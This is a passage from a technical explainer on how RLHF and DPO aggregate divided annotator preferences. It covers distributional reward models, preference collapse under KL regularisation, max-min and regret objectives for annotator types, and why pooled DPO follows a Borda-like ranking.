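The reward model is a language model with an output layer that produces six probabilities. The usual loss for such a model is cross-entropy, $-\sum_j t_j\log q_j$, where $t_j$ is the share of the crowd that chose category $j$ and $q_j$ is the predicted share. This loss depends only on the probabilities given to categories that annotators chose, so it doesn't change with how the remaining probability is split among the other categories.

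Li and colleagues use an optimal transport loss instead. It is the lowest cost of rearranging the predicted distribution into the crowd's, when moving probability between two categories costs the difference between their rewards:

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,|r_i-r_j|,\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=q_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=t_j.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from category $i$ to category $j$. Take a target of [0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0] and two wrong predictions:

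- The prediction [0.9, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0] puts the dissenting tenth in category 3. Moving it to category 2 costs $0.1\times|{-1}-0.5|=0.15$.
- The prediction [0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1] puts it in category 6. Moving it to category 2 costs $0.1\times|{-3}-0.5|=0.35$.

Cross-entropy is infinite for both predictions because neither gives category 2 any probability. If each gave category 2 a probability of 0.001 and left 0.099 on the wrong category, cross-entropy would be 0.79 for both.

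The transport loss does not penalize moving probability between categories 3 and 4, because both carry a reward of −1. A reward model could therefore mistake a harmless but useless response for a helpful but harmful one without increasing the loss, although a safety team would want to keep the two distinct. The tie may be unintentional. Li and colleagues also list separate scores of 1 for "helpful" and −3 for "harmful", which would add up to −2 for category 4. The −1 in the combined table fits a score of −2 for "harmful" instead.

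In the worked example, the costs equal the errors in the average reward. The target averages 0.95, and the two predictions average 0.80 and 0.60. In general, the transport loss is never smaller than the error in the average, so a low loss guarantees an accurate average. That suits the next stage, where the reward for a response is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{6}q_j\,r_j.$$

PPO maximises this expected reward minus the usual KL penalty. Li and colleagues describe the penalty as a bonus that keeps the policy from converging on a single high-reward answer.

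### A crowd played by one language model

Li and colleagues had no ratings from a real crowd, so they used a commercial language model to simulate one. They took 12,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, 8,000 from the helpfulness part and 4,000 from the harmlessness part. For the response that the original annotator had chosen, the model estimated how a wide range of people would divide among the six categories. For the rejected response, they also gave the model that first estimate and told it that people had judged this response worse. The model then played seven personas, including a strict scientist, an impulsive teenager and an eccentric artist, and the updater added their ratings to the estimate.

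The spread in these distributions therefore reflects how one model estimates public opinion and portrays seven stock characters. Li and colleagues acknowledge the resulting bias and suggest collecting real ratings.

The reward model was a 1.3-billion-parameter model from OPT, Meta's family of open models. The policies were OPT models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. For each policy, the team compared the model before reinforcement learning with four PPO-trained versions. One used a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, and the other three used distributional reward models with different losses. In the main test of Llama 2, judges picked the best of the five responses to each prompt, so each version would win 20% of the time by chance. The prompts came from a dataset that was not used in PPO training.

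| Version of Llama 2 | Wins, human judges | Wins, range over seven simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 12.7–16.4% |
| Standard reward model | 17.0% | 17.8–25.5% |
| Distributional, cross-entropy loss | 17.8% | 10.8–20.4% |
| Distributional, Wasserstein loss | 21.9% | 15.2–22.1% |
| Distributional, optimal transport loss | 29.7% | 24.6–31.3% |

The full method had the highest win rate with every judge. The cross-entropy version learned the crowd's distribution from the same ratings but did barely better with human judges than the standard reward model. The gain appeared only with losses that account for the distance between categories, so predicting a distribution was not enough to produce it. The Wasserstein loss is another transport distance, with a different cost function. The simulated judges are weaker evidence than the human ones because the commercial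 model had simulated much the same characters when it supplied the training ratings.

Another evaluation scored responses with the same reward model used in training. It predicted that 30.0% of the crowd would put the responses of the fully trained 2.7-billion-parameter OPT policy in category 1, compared with 24.2% for the policy trained with a standard reward model and 23.5% for the model before reinforcement learning. PPO had trained the policy to raise that reward model's average prediction, so the increase confirms that the optimisation worked but is little evidence that people would agree.

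### The policy receives only an average

None of these evaluations tested whether a policy reflects the crowd's division of opinion, and the reward does not train it to do so. In PPO, a response that everyone puts in category 3 gets the same reward, −1, as one that half the crowd puts in category 1 and half in category 6.

Li and colleagues prove that maximising the expected reward brings responses closer to an ideal distribution, in which everyone chooses category 1, and they interpret this as alignment with the population. The transport distance to the ideal equals 1 minus the expected reward, so the theorem restates the objective. Because the ideal contains no disagreement, moving closer to it does not require the policy to give different answers in proportion to their support. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest passing the whole predicted distribution to the policy update.

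### How a small lead becomes a monopoly

Even a reward that encodes the exact division of opinion can lose it in the next step. Under the KL-penalised objective, if a share $p$ of annotators prefers response A to response B, the reward is a fitted Bradley-Terry score and the reference model is equally likely to give either, the trained policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

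This is why a 60/40 split stays 60/40 at $\beta=1$ but becomes 98/2 at $\beta=0.1$, where the annotators' odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this power law for both RLHF and DPO in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, and give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of $\beta$. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's choice.

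| Annotators' split | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Setting $\beta=1$, or any other single value, would not make Li and colleagues' method reproduce the crowd's distribution for every split of opinion, because an average rating is not a Bradley-Terry score. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators puts A in category 1 and B in category 3, and the rest do the reverse. The gap in average reward is then $4p-2$. At $\beta=1$, with a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the policy produces A 60% of the time for a 60/40 split, but only 83% for a 90/10 split and 88% when annotators are unanimous.

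*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, May 2024) introduced the term preference collapse. In an appendix on small values of $\beta$, Xiao and colleagues calculate that at $\beta=0.1$ the policy gives any answer preferred by more than 70% of annotators more than 99% of the time. Their main argument is that the reference model skews the policy even at $\beta=1$, where the policy's odds are the annotators' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If annotators prefer A by 60/40 and the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the policy gives A 93% of the time. If the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, the policy gives A 14% of the time. Preference collapse in their sense can therefore favour either the majority or the minority, depending on the reference model, which has not yet been trained on preferences.

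Reference models normally favor one of two responses heavily. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt and calculated each one's share of their combined probability under the reference model. The shares clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be the reason, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

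Some apparent remedies do not remove the distortion. A perfect reward model does not help, because the distortion happens after scoring. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but the target is still wrong. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence keeps the reference model's influence and in general adds a new distortion, which remains even at $\beta=1$ with an even-handed reference model.

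### A regulariser that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues then worked backwards from the policy they wanted. They call a policy preference-matching if it gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

For any two responses, this policy's odds equal the Bradley-Terry odds. The team restricts the goal to prompts that have no single correct answer.

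The problem is to find a function $R$ such that maximising the average of $r+R(\pi)$ produces this policy. With finitely many responses, the objective is $\sum_i\pi_i\,(r_i+R(\pi_i))$, subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum, no shift of probability between responses helps, which gives

$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_i R'(\pi_i)=\text{constant}.$$

In a preference-matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once gives a differential equation, $\pi R''+2R'+1/\pi=0$, whose solutions are

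$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The two constants add a fixed amount to the objective and don't affect which policy is best, which leaves $-\log\pi$. Its average over the policy's responses is the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The matching objective is therefore reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. For the 60/40 pair, if B's reward is 0 and A's is 0.405, always giving A scores 0.405, while giving A 60% of the time scores $0.243+0.673=0.916$, the highest value possible.

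The plain version failed on real language models. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token in a text is, and it is usually low for fluent text. For a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, perplexity was about 7 after standard training and 2,344 after training with the matching objective. The difference was smaller for Llama 2 (5.48 and 7.15), but one of its responses was just the word "thank" repeated.

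Xiao and colleagues suspect that the model produces nonsense because there are so many possible responses. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. If each nonsense sequence scores 20 points below the one sensible response, each is only two billionths as likely as the sensible response, but together they are five times as likely. The reference model had been suppressing such text, and the matching objective removes the reference model.

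A conditional version partly restores it. This version applies the entropy term where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty, with a weight of 1, below the threshold. Xiao and colleagues prove that the resulting policy still matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. The proof concerns whole responses, but the thresholds they tested (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) make sense only for single tokens, because at most three responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more.

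The team trained Llama 2 and OPT with PPO on HH-RLHF. They sampled pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the policy's split of probability within each pair and the reward model's. For Llama 2 at $\beta=1$, the average fell from 2.23 with the standard penalty to 1.57 with the conditional version. Both averages are large, since a policy that always chose a response the reward model gave 11% would have a divergence of about 2.2, and one that always chose a response given 21% would have a divergence of about 1.6.

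The headline result for OPT was a fall from 1.16 to 0.68, at $\beta=0.1$. The team divided the learned reward by $\beta$ in both training and measurement, reasoning that this might correct a poorly calibrated reward model. If the original reward was accurate, however, dividing it by 0.1 turned a 60/40 preference into a 98/2 target. At $\beta=1$, which leaves the reward unchanged, the best result for OPT was a fall from 1.17 to 0.89.

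The method lowered the entropy of the responses, even though it is based on an entropy bonus. For Llama 2 at $\beta=1$ and a threshold of 0.3, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while average length rose from 108 tokens to 254. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on text to which the reference model already assigns high probability.

Even a policy that matched annotators' preferences exactly would match them over wordings rather than opinions. Suppose annotators prefer any argument for expanding car-free streets to any argument against it 60% of the time, and the policy can produce three wordings of the argument for and one of the argument against. A preference-matching policy gives each wording for expansion a weight of 1.5 and the one against a weight of 1, so 82% of its responses favor expansion.

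### Disputes over the cause, and gentler corrections

Despite these criticisms, most implementations still used the KL penalty as their regulariser in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and researchers have tended to drop alternatives from the next model in the same line of research.

Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to reward maximisation, which the penalty counteracts. The formulas support the second explanation. Xiao and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, even if annotators prefer it by only 51/49. The penalty makes the policy's responses more varied, but usually by too little, and it pulls them towards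 the reference model's distribution. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, which makes rare outcomes more valuable. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a 60/40 split.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that collapse is often the correct solution to the stated problem, so a better optimiser would reach it more reliably. They also show that reversing the KL divergence, a common suggestion, does not reliably help. Their remedy raises the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, until all good responses are equally likely under the optimal policy. This works well for a problem with several correct solutions, but it does not aim to match the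 split in a divided crowd, since two acceptable answers with 60/40 support would each get half the output.

Actual training may narrow a policy further than these formulas predict, because they assume a model that can represent the optimal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where a response is either valid or invalid. It argues qualitatively that if the model cannot represent the ideal spread over valid responses, a small $\beta$ pushes it towards a few of them. Game-theoretic alignment trains a policy to win comparisons against another policy. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that this method cannot match preferences exactly either when the payoff is a smooth function of the preference probabilities.

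Two groups returned to entropy but kept the reference model. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, later retitled *Beyond RLHF* (2025), Yun, Kim and colleagues point out that, even as developers collect ever more data, the reference model distorts the policy if $\beta$ stays fixed, and the policy becomes deterministic if $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. They add an entropy term with weight $\gamma$ to the standard objective and prove that, with this term and no KL penalty, the policy's error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of comparisons.

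That error is the distance to an assumed target policy, whose odds raised to the power $\gamma$ give the annotators' odds. In practice $\gamma$ is usually between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.5$, annotators who split 60/40 imply a target of 69/31, so a policy that converges to the target does not represent the annotators proportionally. In a summarisation test that measured quality but not proportions, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with the objective won 84.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 82.0% for standard RLHF.

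Slocum and colleagues separate the two jobs that the KL penalty does at once. One weight, $\alpha$, rewards entropy, and another, $\beta$, penalises text that the reference model finds unlikely. For two responses, the optimal policy's odds are then

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives standard RLHF, and $\alpha=1$ with $\beta=0$ gives Xiao and colleagues' plain objective. In the earlier case, annotators prefer A by 60/40 but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time. After standard RLHF, the model gives A 14% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 87% at $\beta=0.1$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it gives A 55% of the time, close to the annotators' 60%, and the reference model can still make nonsense less likely.

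The correction can be trained offline. Slocum and colleagues turned their objective into a loss on stored pairs, as Rafailov and colleagues had done for the standard objective with DPO, and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF. The model's responses became more varied and lost less quality than with the usual method of sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities one token at a time. When models got many attempts at hard mathematics problems, the new method solved more than DPO did, but DPO was better on easy and medium problems.

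Quality still fell as $\alpha$ approached 1, the proportional setting, and the best results came from values between 1 and the standard training setting. Slocum and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement in the data is error. If all annotators prefer A but a fifth of their judgments are mistakes, a proportional policy gives the worse response 20% of the time. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, this falls to 6%. But the same setting would also reduce a genuine 20% minority preference to 6%, and pooled comparisons look identical in the two cases.

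## 2024 and 2025: annotators of several unknown types

If a dataset records who made each judgment, developers can tell a minority view from careless mistakes, because someone with a different view will express it repeatedly. From 2024, several teams modelled annotators as a mixture of a few types, with one reward function per type. Most of these methods must infer each annotator's type from that person's choices. The earliest method trained its policy online with PPO, but later ones worked mainly from stored comparisons. Online training mattered less than what the data recorded about annotators and which rule combined the types' rewards.

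### Training for the worst-off type

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first proved a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a type. Pooled training fits the average of the types' choice probabilities, weighted by their shares of the crowd. With two types, this average differs from one type's own probabilities by the other type's share times the difference between them. In an 80/20 crowd, the pooled model is therefore off by 0.8 of the difference for the minority and by only 0.2 for the majority. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the error carries over to the weights $\phi$:

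$$\|\phi_{\text{pooled}}-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the share of type $u$, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector. A second theorem bounds the alignment gap, which is the reward (net of the KL penalty) that a type loses because the policy maximises the pooled reward instead of the type's own. This bound also rises as a type becomes smaller or more distinctive.

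Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward. But the gap is relative to a policy tailored to each type, and no single policy can equal two different tailored policies, however many reward models went into it. Even with a perfect reward model for every type, developers must still decide how one policy should divide the losses. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which maximises the reward of the worst-off type:

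$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

They learn the rewards $r_u$ with expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting mixtures that alternates between two steps. The developers fix the number of types and give each one a reward model. The first step assigns each annotator to the type whose reward model gives the highest combined probability to all of that annotator's choices. The second step trains each reward model on the comparisons made by the annotators currently assigned to its type. The steps repeat until the fit converges.

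The algorithm then trains the policy with PPO. In each round, it finds the type with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy on that type's reward. The training is online, but people supply no new judgments.

The max-min rule does not weight types by size. Suppose 80% of annotators value response A at 1 and B at 0, and the rest do the reverse. Without the KL penalty, the worst-off type does best when the policy gives each response half the time, even if the minority is only 1% of annotators. If a third response is worth 0.6 to everyone, the policy always gives that response. The rule can therefore protect a minority, but it does not reproduce the proportions of annotators who prefer each response.

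In a first experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. The policy trained on one pooled reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote positive, short ones. This is an easy case, since one review can satisfy both groups.

The larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group was ten times the size of the other, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Expectation-maximisation sorted every annotator into the correct group after four iterations, though the team had set the number of types to the true value of two.

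The team then trained policies for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with those of the original Tulu 2 on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences in turn. The table gives the win rate for each group. In the unequal case, the second group is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
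| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The mixture of reward models learned from equal groups, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. Max-min training gained between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points over that row. With 50 prompts, sampling error can shift a win rate by about seven points, so most of these gains could be due to chance. It is much clearer that the single reward model fails on a small minority than that max-min training helps. *MPO* (2025) also reports practical limitations of max-min training and proposes mixing preferences in a post-processing step instead.

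### Known groups and stored comparisons

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, kept the worst-case idea but dropped the reward models, PPO and the inference of types. Their data state each annotator's group, such as a country, and they add the group to the prompt. Group Robust Preference Optimization then minimises the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest:

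$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. The algorithm gives every group a weight. After drawing a comparison from a group, it raises that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a DPO step in proportion to the group's weight. The method is offline.

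Because the prompt names the group, the policy can answer Mexican and Pakistani users differently instead of finding a compromise. The "worst" group here is the one with the highest loss, which measures how well the policy predicts a group's choices, not how much the group likes its responses. If one group splits 95/5 on a typical pair and another splits 60/40, even perfect predictions have average losses of 0.20 and 0.67, so the algorithm keeps shifting weight to the second group when there is nothing left to learn about it.

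Ramesh and colleagues found that, on opinion data from several countries, their method improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that the max-min objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance. They also explored a compromise between it and the standard objective.

### Soft membership and regret

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combined unknown types with offline training. Their method starts with $K$ copies of the reference model, one for each type. Each copy defines an implicit reward through the usual DPO formula, so it also gives a probability for any choice an annotator makes. The first step of each iteration calculates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

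$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{w_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l}w_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the annotator's $j$-th choice, $P_k$ is its probability under policy $k$, and $w_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$. The second step updates the shares and trains every policy with DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each one by the probability that its annotator belongs to that policy's type.

Suppose an annotator has made two choices. The first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.6, and the second type's policy gives each 0.5, so the products are 0.36 and 0.25. Chakraborty and colleagues' method would assign this annotator entirely to the first type. If the two types have equal shares, the soft version gives the first type 59% and the second 41%, which better reflects how little evidence two choices provide.

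Chidambaram and colleagues argue that soft membership has better theoretical guarantees than hard assignment. They concede that expectation-maximisation depends on its starting point and can settle at a saddle point instead of the best fit. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* criticises the method as complex and lacking guarantees.

The $K$ policies can serve users whose type is known. For everyone else, Chidambaram and colleagues train one policy to minimise the largest regret. A type's regret is the difference between the average reward it would get from its own policy and the average reward it gets from the shared one. Regret avoids a problem with the max-min rule, as two equally common types show:

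| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for response X | 10 | 0 |
| Reward for response Y | 7 | 2 |

Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min rule always gives Y, because the worst-off type then gets 2 instead of 0. Adding 10 to both of type 2's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes type 1 the worst off, so the max-min rule always gives X. Adding a constant to a type's rewards does not change its regret. In both cases, the policy with the smallest maximum regret gives X 60% of the time, which leaves each type 1.2 points below its best outcome on average.

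Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which other responses the policy could have given. Adding a response that only type 1 loves would raise type 1's regret under every existing response and shift the compromise in type 1's favour.

Minimising regret exactly would require continual sampling from the shared policy and access to all $K$ other policies. Chidambaram and colleagues use a less demanding approximation that alternates between a few batches of weighted DPO on stored comparisons and an update that gives more weight to types with high regret. Estimating regret still requires some sampling, because it is defined as an average over the policy's own responses. The samples affect the weight given to each type, but the policy does not train on them directly.

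In a test based on opinion surveys, simulated annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions. The largest regret was 1.73 for the new method, 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for sampling evenly from the separate policies. Even when the researchers picked the best separate policy for each country, it predicted choices more accurately than ordinary DPO only for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), and was less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

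### Why two-way comparisons can hide the types

Expectation-maximisation can find annotator types only if the data distinguish them. For example, two crowds of annotators might each rank three responses, a, b and c. In the divided crowd, half the annotators rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In the random crowd, all six possible rankings are equally common.

| Question | Divided crowd | Random crowd |
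|---|---|---|
| a or b? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| b or c? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| a or c? | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Which of the three is best? | a 50%, b 0%, c 50% | 33% each |
| Of those who prefer a to b, how many prefer b to c? | 100% | 33% |

If each annotator makes one two-way comparison, no amount of data can tell these crowds apart. Asking each annotator for the best of three can, and full rankings would show that four of the six orders never occur in the divided crowd. Two comparisons per annotator also separate the crowds, if the dataset records that the same person made both (last row).

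Chidambaram and colleagues prove the negative result for rewards of the form $\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists features of a response, such as relevance and style, and $\theta$ holds an annotator's weights for them. If half the crowd has weights $\theta$ and half has $-\theta$, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\theta\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\theta\cdot d)=\tfrac12,$$

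where $d$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The result is one half for every pair and every $\theta$, so the data cannot reveal whether the two camps disagree about relevance, about style or about nothing at all.

For choices among three or more responses, they apply a 2012 econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which shows that the distribution of weights across annotators can be identified from one choice per person. The theorem requires that the distribution not have extremely heavy tails, that the features vary freely over some range around zero, and that an annotator's weights be independent of the responses shown. It also assumes the linear reward and Bradley-Terry-style randomness.

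Without that structure, asking annotators for their favourite response does not always reveal how their preferences are distributed. Suppose half of one crowd ranks four responses a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them b, a, d, c. In a second crowd, half rank them a, b, d, c and half rank them b, a, c, d. Whichever of the four responses annotators are given to choose from, each response is the favourite as often in one crowd as in the other. But people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d in the first crowd, and d to c in the second. Full rankings, or several comparisons linked to the same annotator, would reveal the difference.

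Developers sometimes collect richer data and then discard part of it, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they split their contractors' rankings into pairs. Keeping the rankings whole would preserve information about annotator types without requiring more human judgments.

Many two-way comparisons from one person can also identify that person's weights. But the number of sufficiently varied comparisons needed grows with the number of features, which makes this impractical for a neural reward model with thousands of features. Grouping annotators into types reduces the number each person must make, because it pools data from similar annotators. This explains how the method could work with two-way choices in the survey experiment, where each annotator made 32 judgments.

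Chidambaram and colleagues tested the harder case with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, and only one choice per simulated annotator. For the opposite pair, two-way choices gave accuracies of 51.5% and 55.0%, and three-way choices gave 58.4% for both. Training with the true labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse than two-way ones (63.4% against 65.1%), and ordinary DPO did best of the three methods at 66.6%. Three-way choices therefore helped where the theory predicts, but identifiability concerns unlimited data and does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the types in a finite dataset.

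### Which combinations of rewards are well defined

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali and colleagues, 2025) asks what a single policy should maximise if the annotators' types are known. It requires the answer to be the same for every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards changes none of that type's choices, so it must not change the answer.

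They prove that any rule meeting this requirement is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. The rule computes a response's combined reward from only the types' rewards for that response. If shifting each type's rewards by its own constant $c_u$ must leave the comparison between two responses unchanged, the difference in their combined rewards can depend only on the difference in each type's rewards. Under mild conditions such as continuity, only affine functions have this property.

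Max-min fails the test, as the example with X and Y shows. Nash welfare, which multiplies the types' rewards, also fails, because it ranks Y above X before the shift (14 to 0) and X above Y after it (100 to 84). The average passes, because X leads Y by 0.5 in both cases. Among weighted sums, Shirali and colleagues consider the average over the population the natural choice, since any other weights would count some people more than others. They add that this is a social decision and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

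The proof needs a slightly stronger requirement than the stated one, which concerns only the order of responses. The cube of the average reward also preserves that order, but it is not affine. However, the KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, which the cube changes. The theorem does not cover minimising the largest regret, because regret compares a type's reward with what that type could have had from other responses. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to max-min training on Bradley-Terry rewards, but not to every egalitarian rule.

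Averaging rewards also assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks a response 95% of the time has a reward gap of 2.94, and someone who picks it 73% of the time has a gap of 1, so the first person has about three times as much influence on the average. If the second person is merely less attentive, the average gives their preference too little weight.

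### Why DPO misses the average

In pooled data, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to another is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ over types, where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s reward gap between the two responses. DPO fits this probability as though it were $\sigma$ of the average gap. The two are equal if all types have the same gap, but they generally differ because $\sigma$ flattens out. A gap of 1 raises a response's win rate with a type from 50% to 73%, while a gap of 4 raises it only to 98%, so intense preferences count for much less than they would in the average gap.

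Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect with three equally common types who judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average reward** | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they beat short and long ones in 50.3% of comparisons each. DPO therefore ranks medium first, with a reward 0.013 above the other two, although its average reward is 0.33 below theirs. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that produces all three lengths equally often, the policy that maximises average reward produces medium summaries about 2% of the time, and the DPO policy produces them 36% of the time.

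DPO follows the Borda count here, so its ranking depends on which alternatives annotators saw. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of annotator value three responses at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average, and DPO ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset, but at 4% DPO ranks the first response highest. Online DPO would not remove this dependence, because it draws the alternatives from a policy that changes during training.

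To see how often such shifts matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to estimate rewards for political groups. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. On a question about buying an electric vehicle, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. For most questions, however, the Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, which the researchers suggest is because the groups' answers were often similar. The damage from pooling thus depends on the subject and may be small where groups mostly agree.

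### What linked judgments can correct

Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown that it is not always possible to tell from anonymous comparisons which response has the higher average reward, and Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of choice. One of their proofs considers a population in which a few people care intensely and the rest are indifferent. If everyone has a reward gap of 1 between two responses, the preferred one wins 73% of the time. If 1% of people have a gap of 100 and the rest are indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but the response wins only 50.5% of the time. As the first group shrinks and its gap grows to keep the average at 1, the win rate approaches 50%.

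Linking two judgments by the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues use a more accurate approximation of the win rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u[\Delta_u],$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap. Anonymous data cannot supply the variance. With linked judgments, a model can learn how likely one person is to make two particular choices, and this gives an estimate of the variance. DPO with the extra term remains offline, and the dataset needs only an anonymous identifier for each annotator, not a type.

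The correction's extra term moves the predicted win rate for a pair of responses towards 50%, so the policy must have a larger gap between them to fit the same data. If the variance of the gap is below 4, the correction cannot change which of the two ranks higher. In the summary example, the variance for medium against short is 3.6, so the correction slightly widens medium's lead when it should reverse that lead.

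The correction did better in a simulation with 40 responses arranged on a circle and three annotator types with different favourites. DPO favoured the middle position, although average reward was highest near the two outer positions. At its theoretical strength, the correction shifted the policy to the outer positions, and doubling the strength shifted it further. The approximation works for some populations but is not a general solution.

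### A correct loss that discards disagreement

Shirali and colleagues then suppose that developers have the best possible data, in which one annotator of every type judges every pair. They look for a direct loss, one that trains the policy without separate reward models, and want it to be consistent, meaning that with enough data it finds the policy with the highest average reward. With $K$ equally common types, one such loss is

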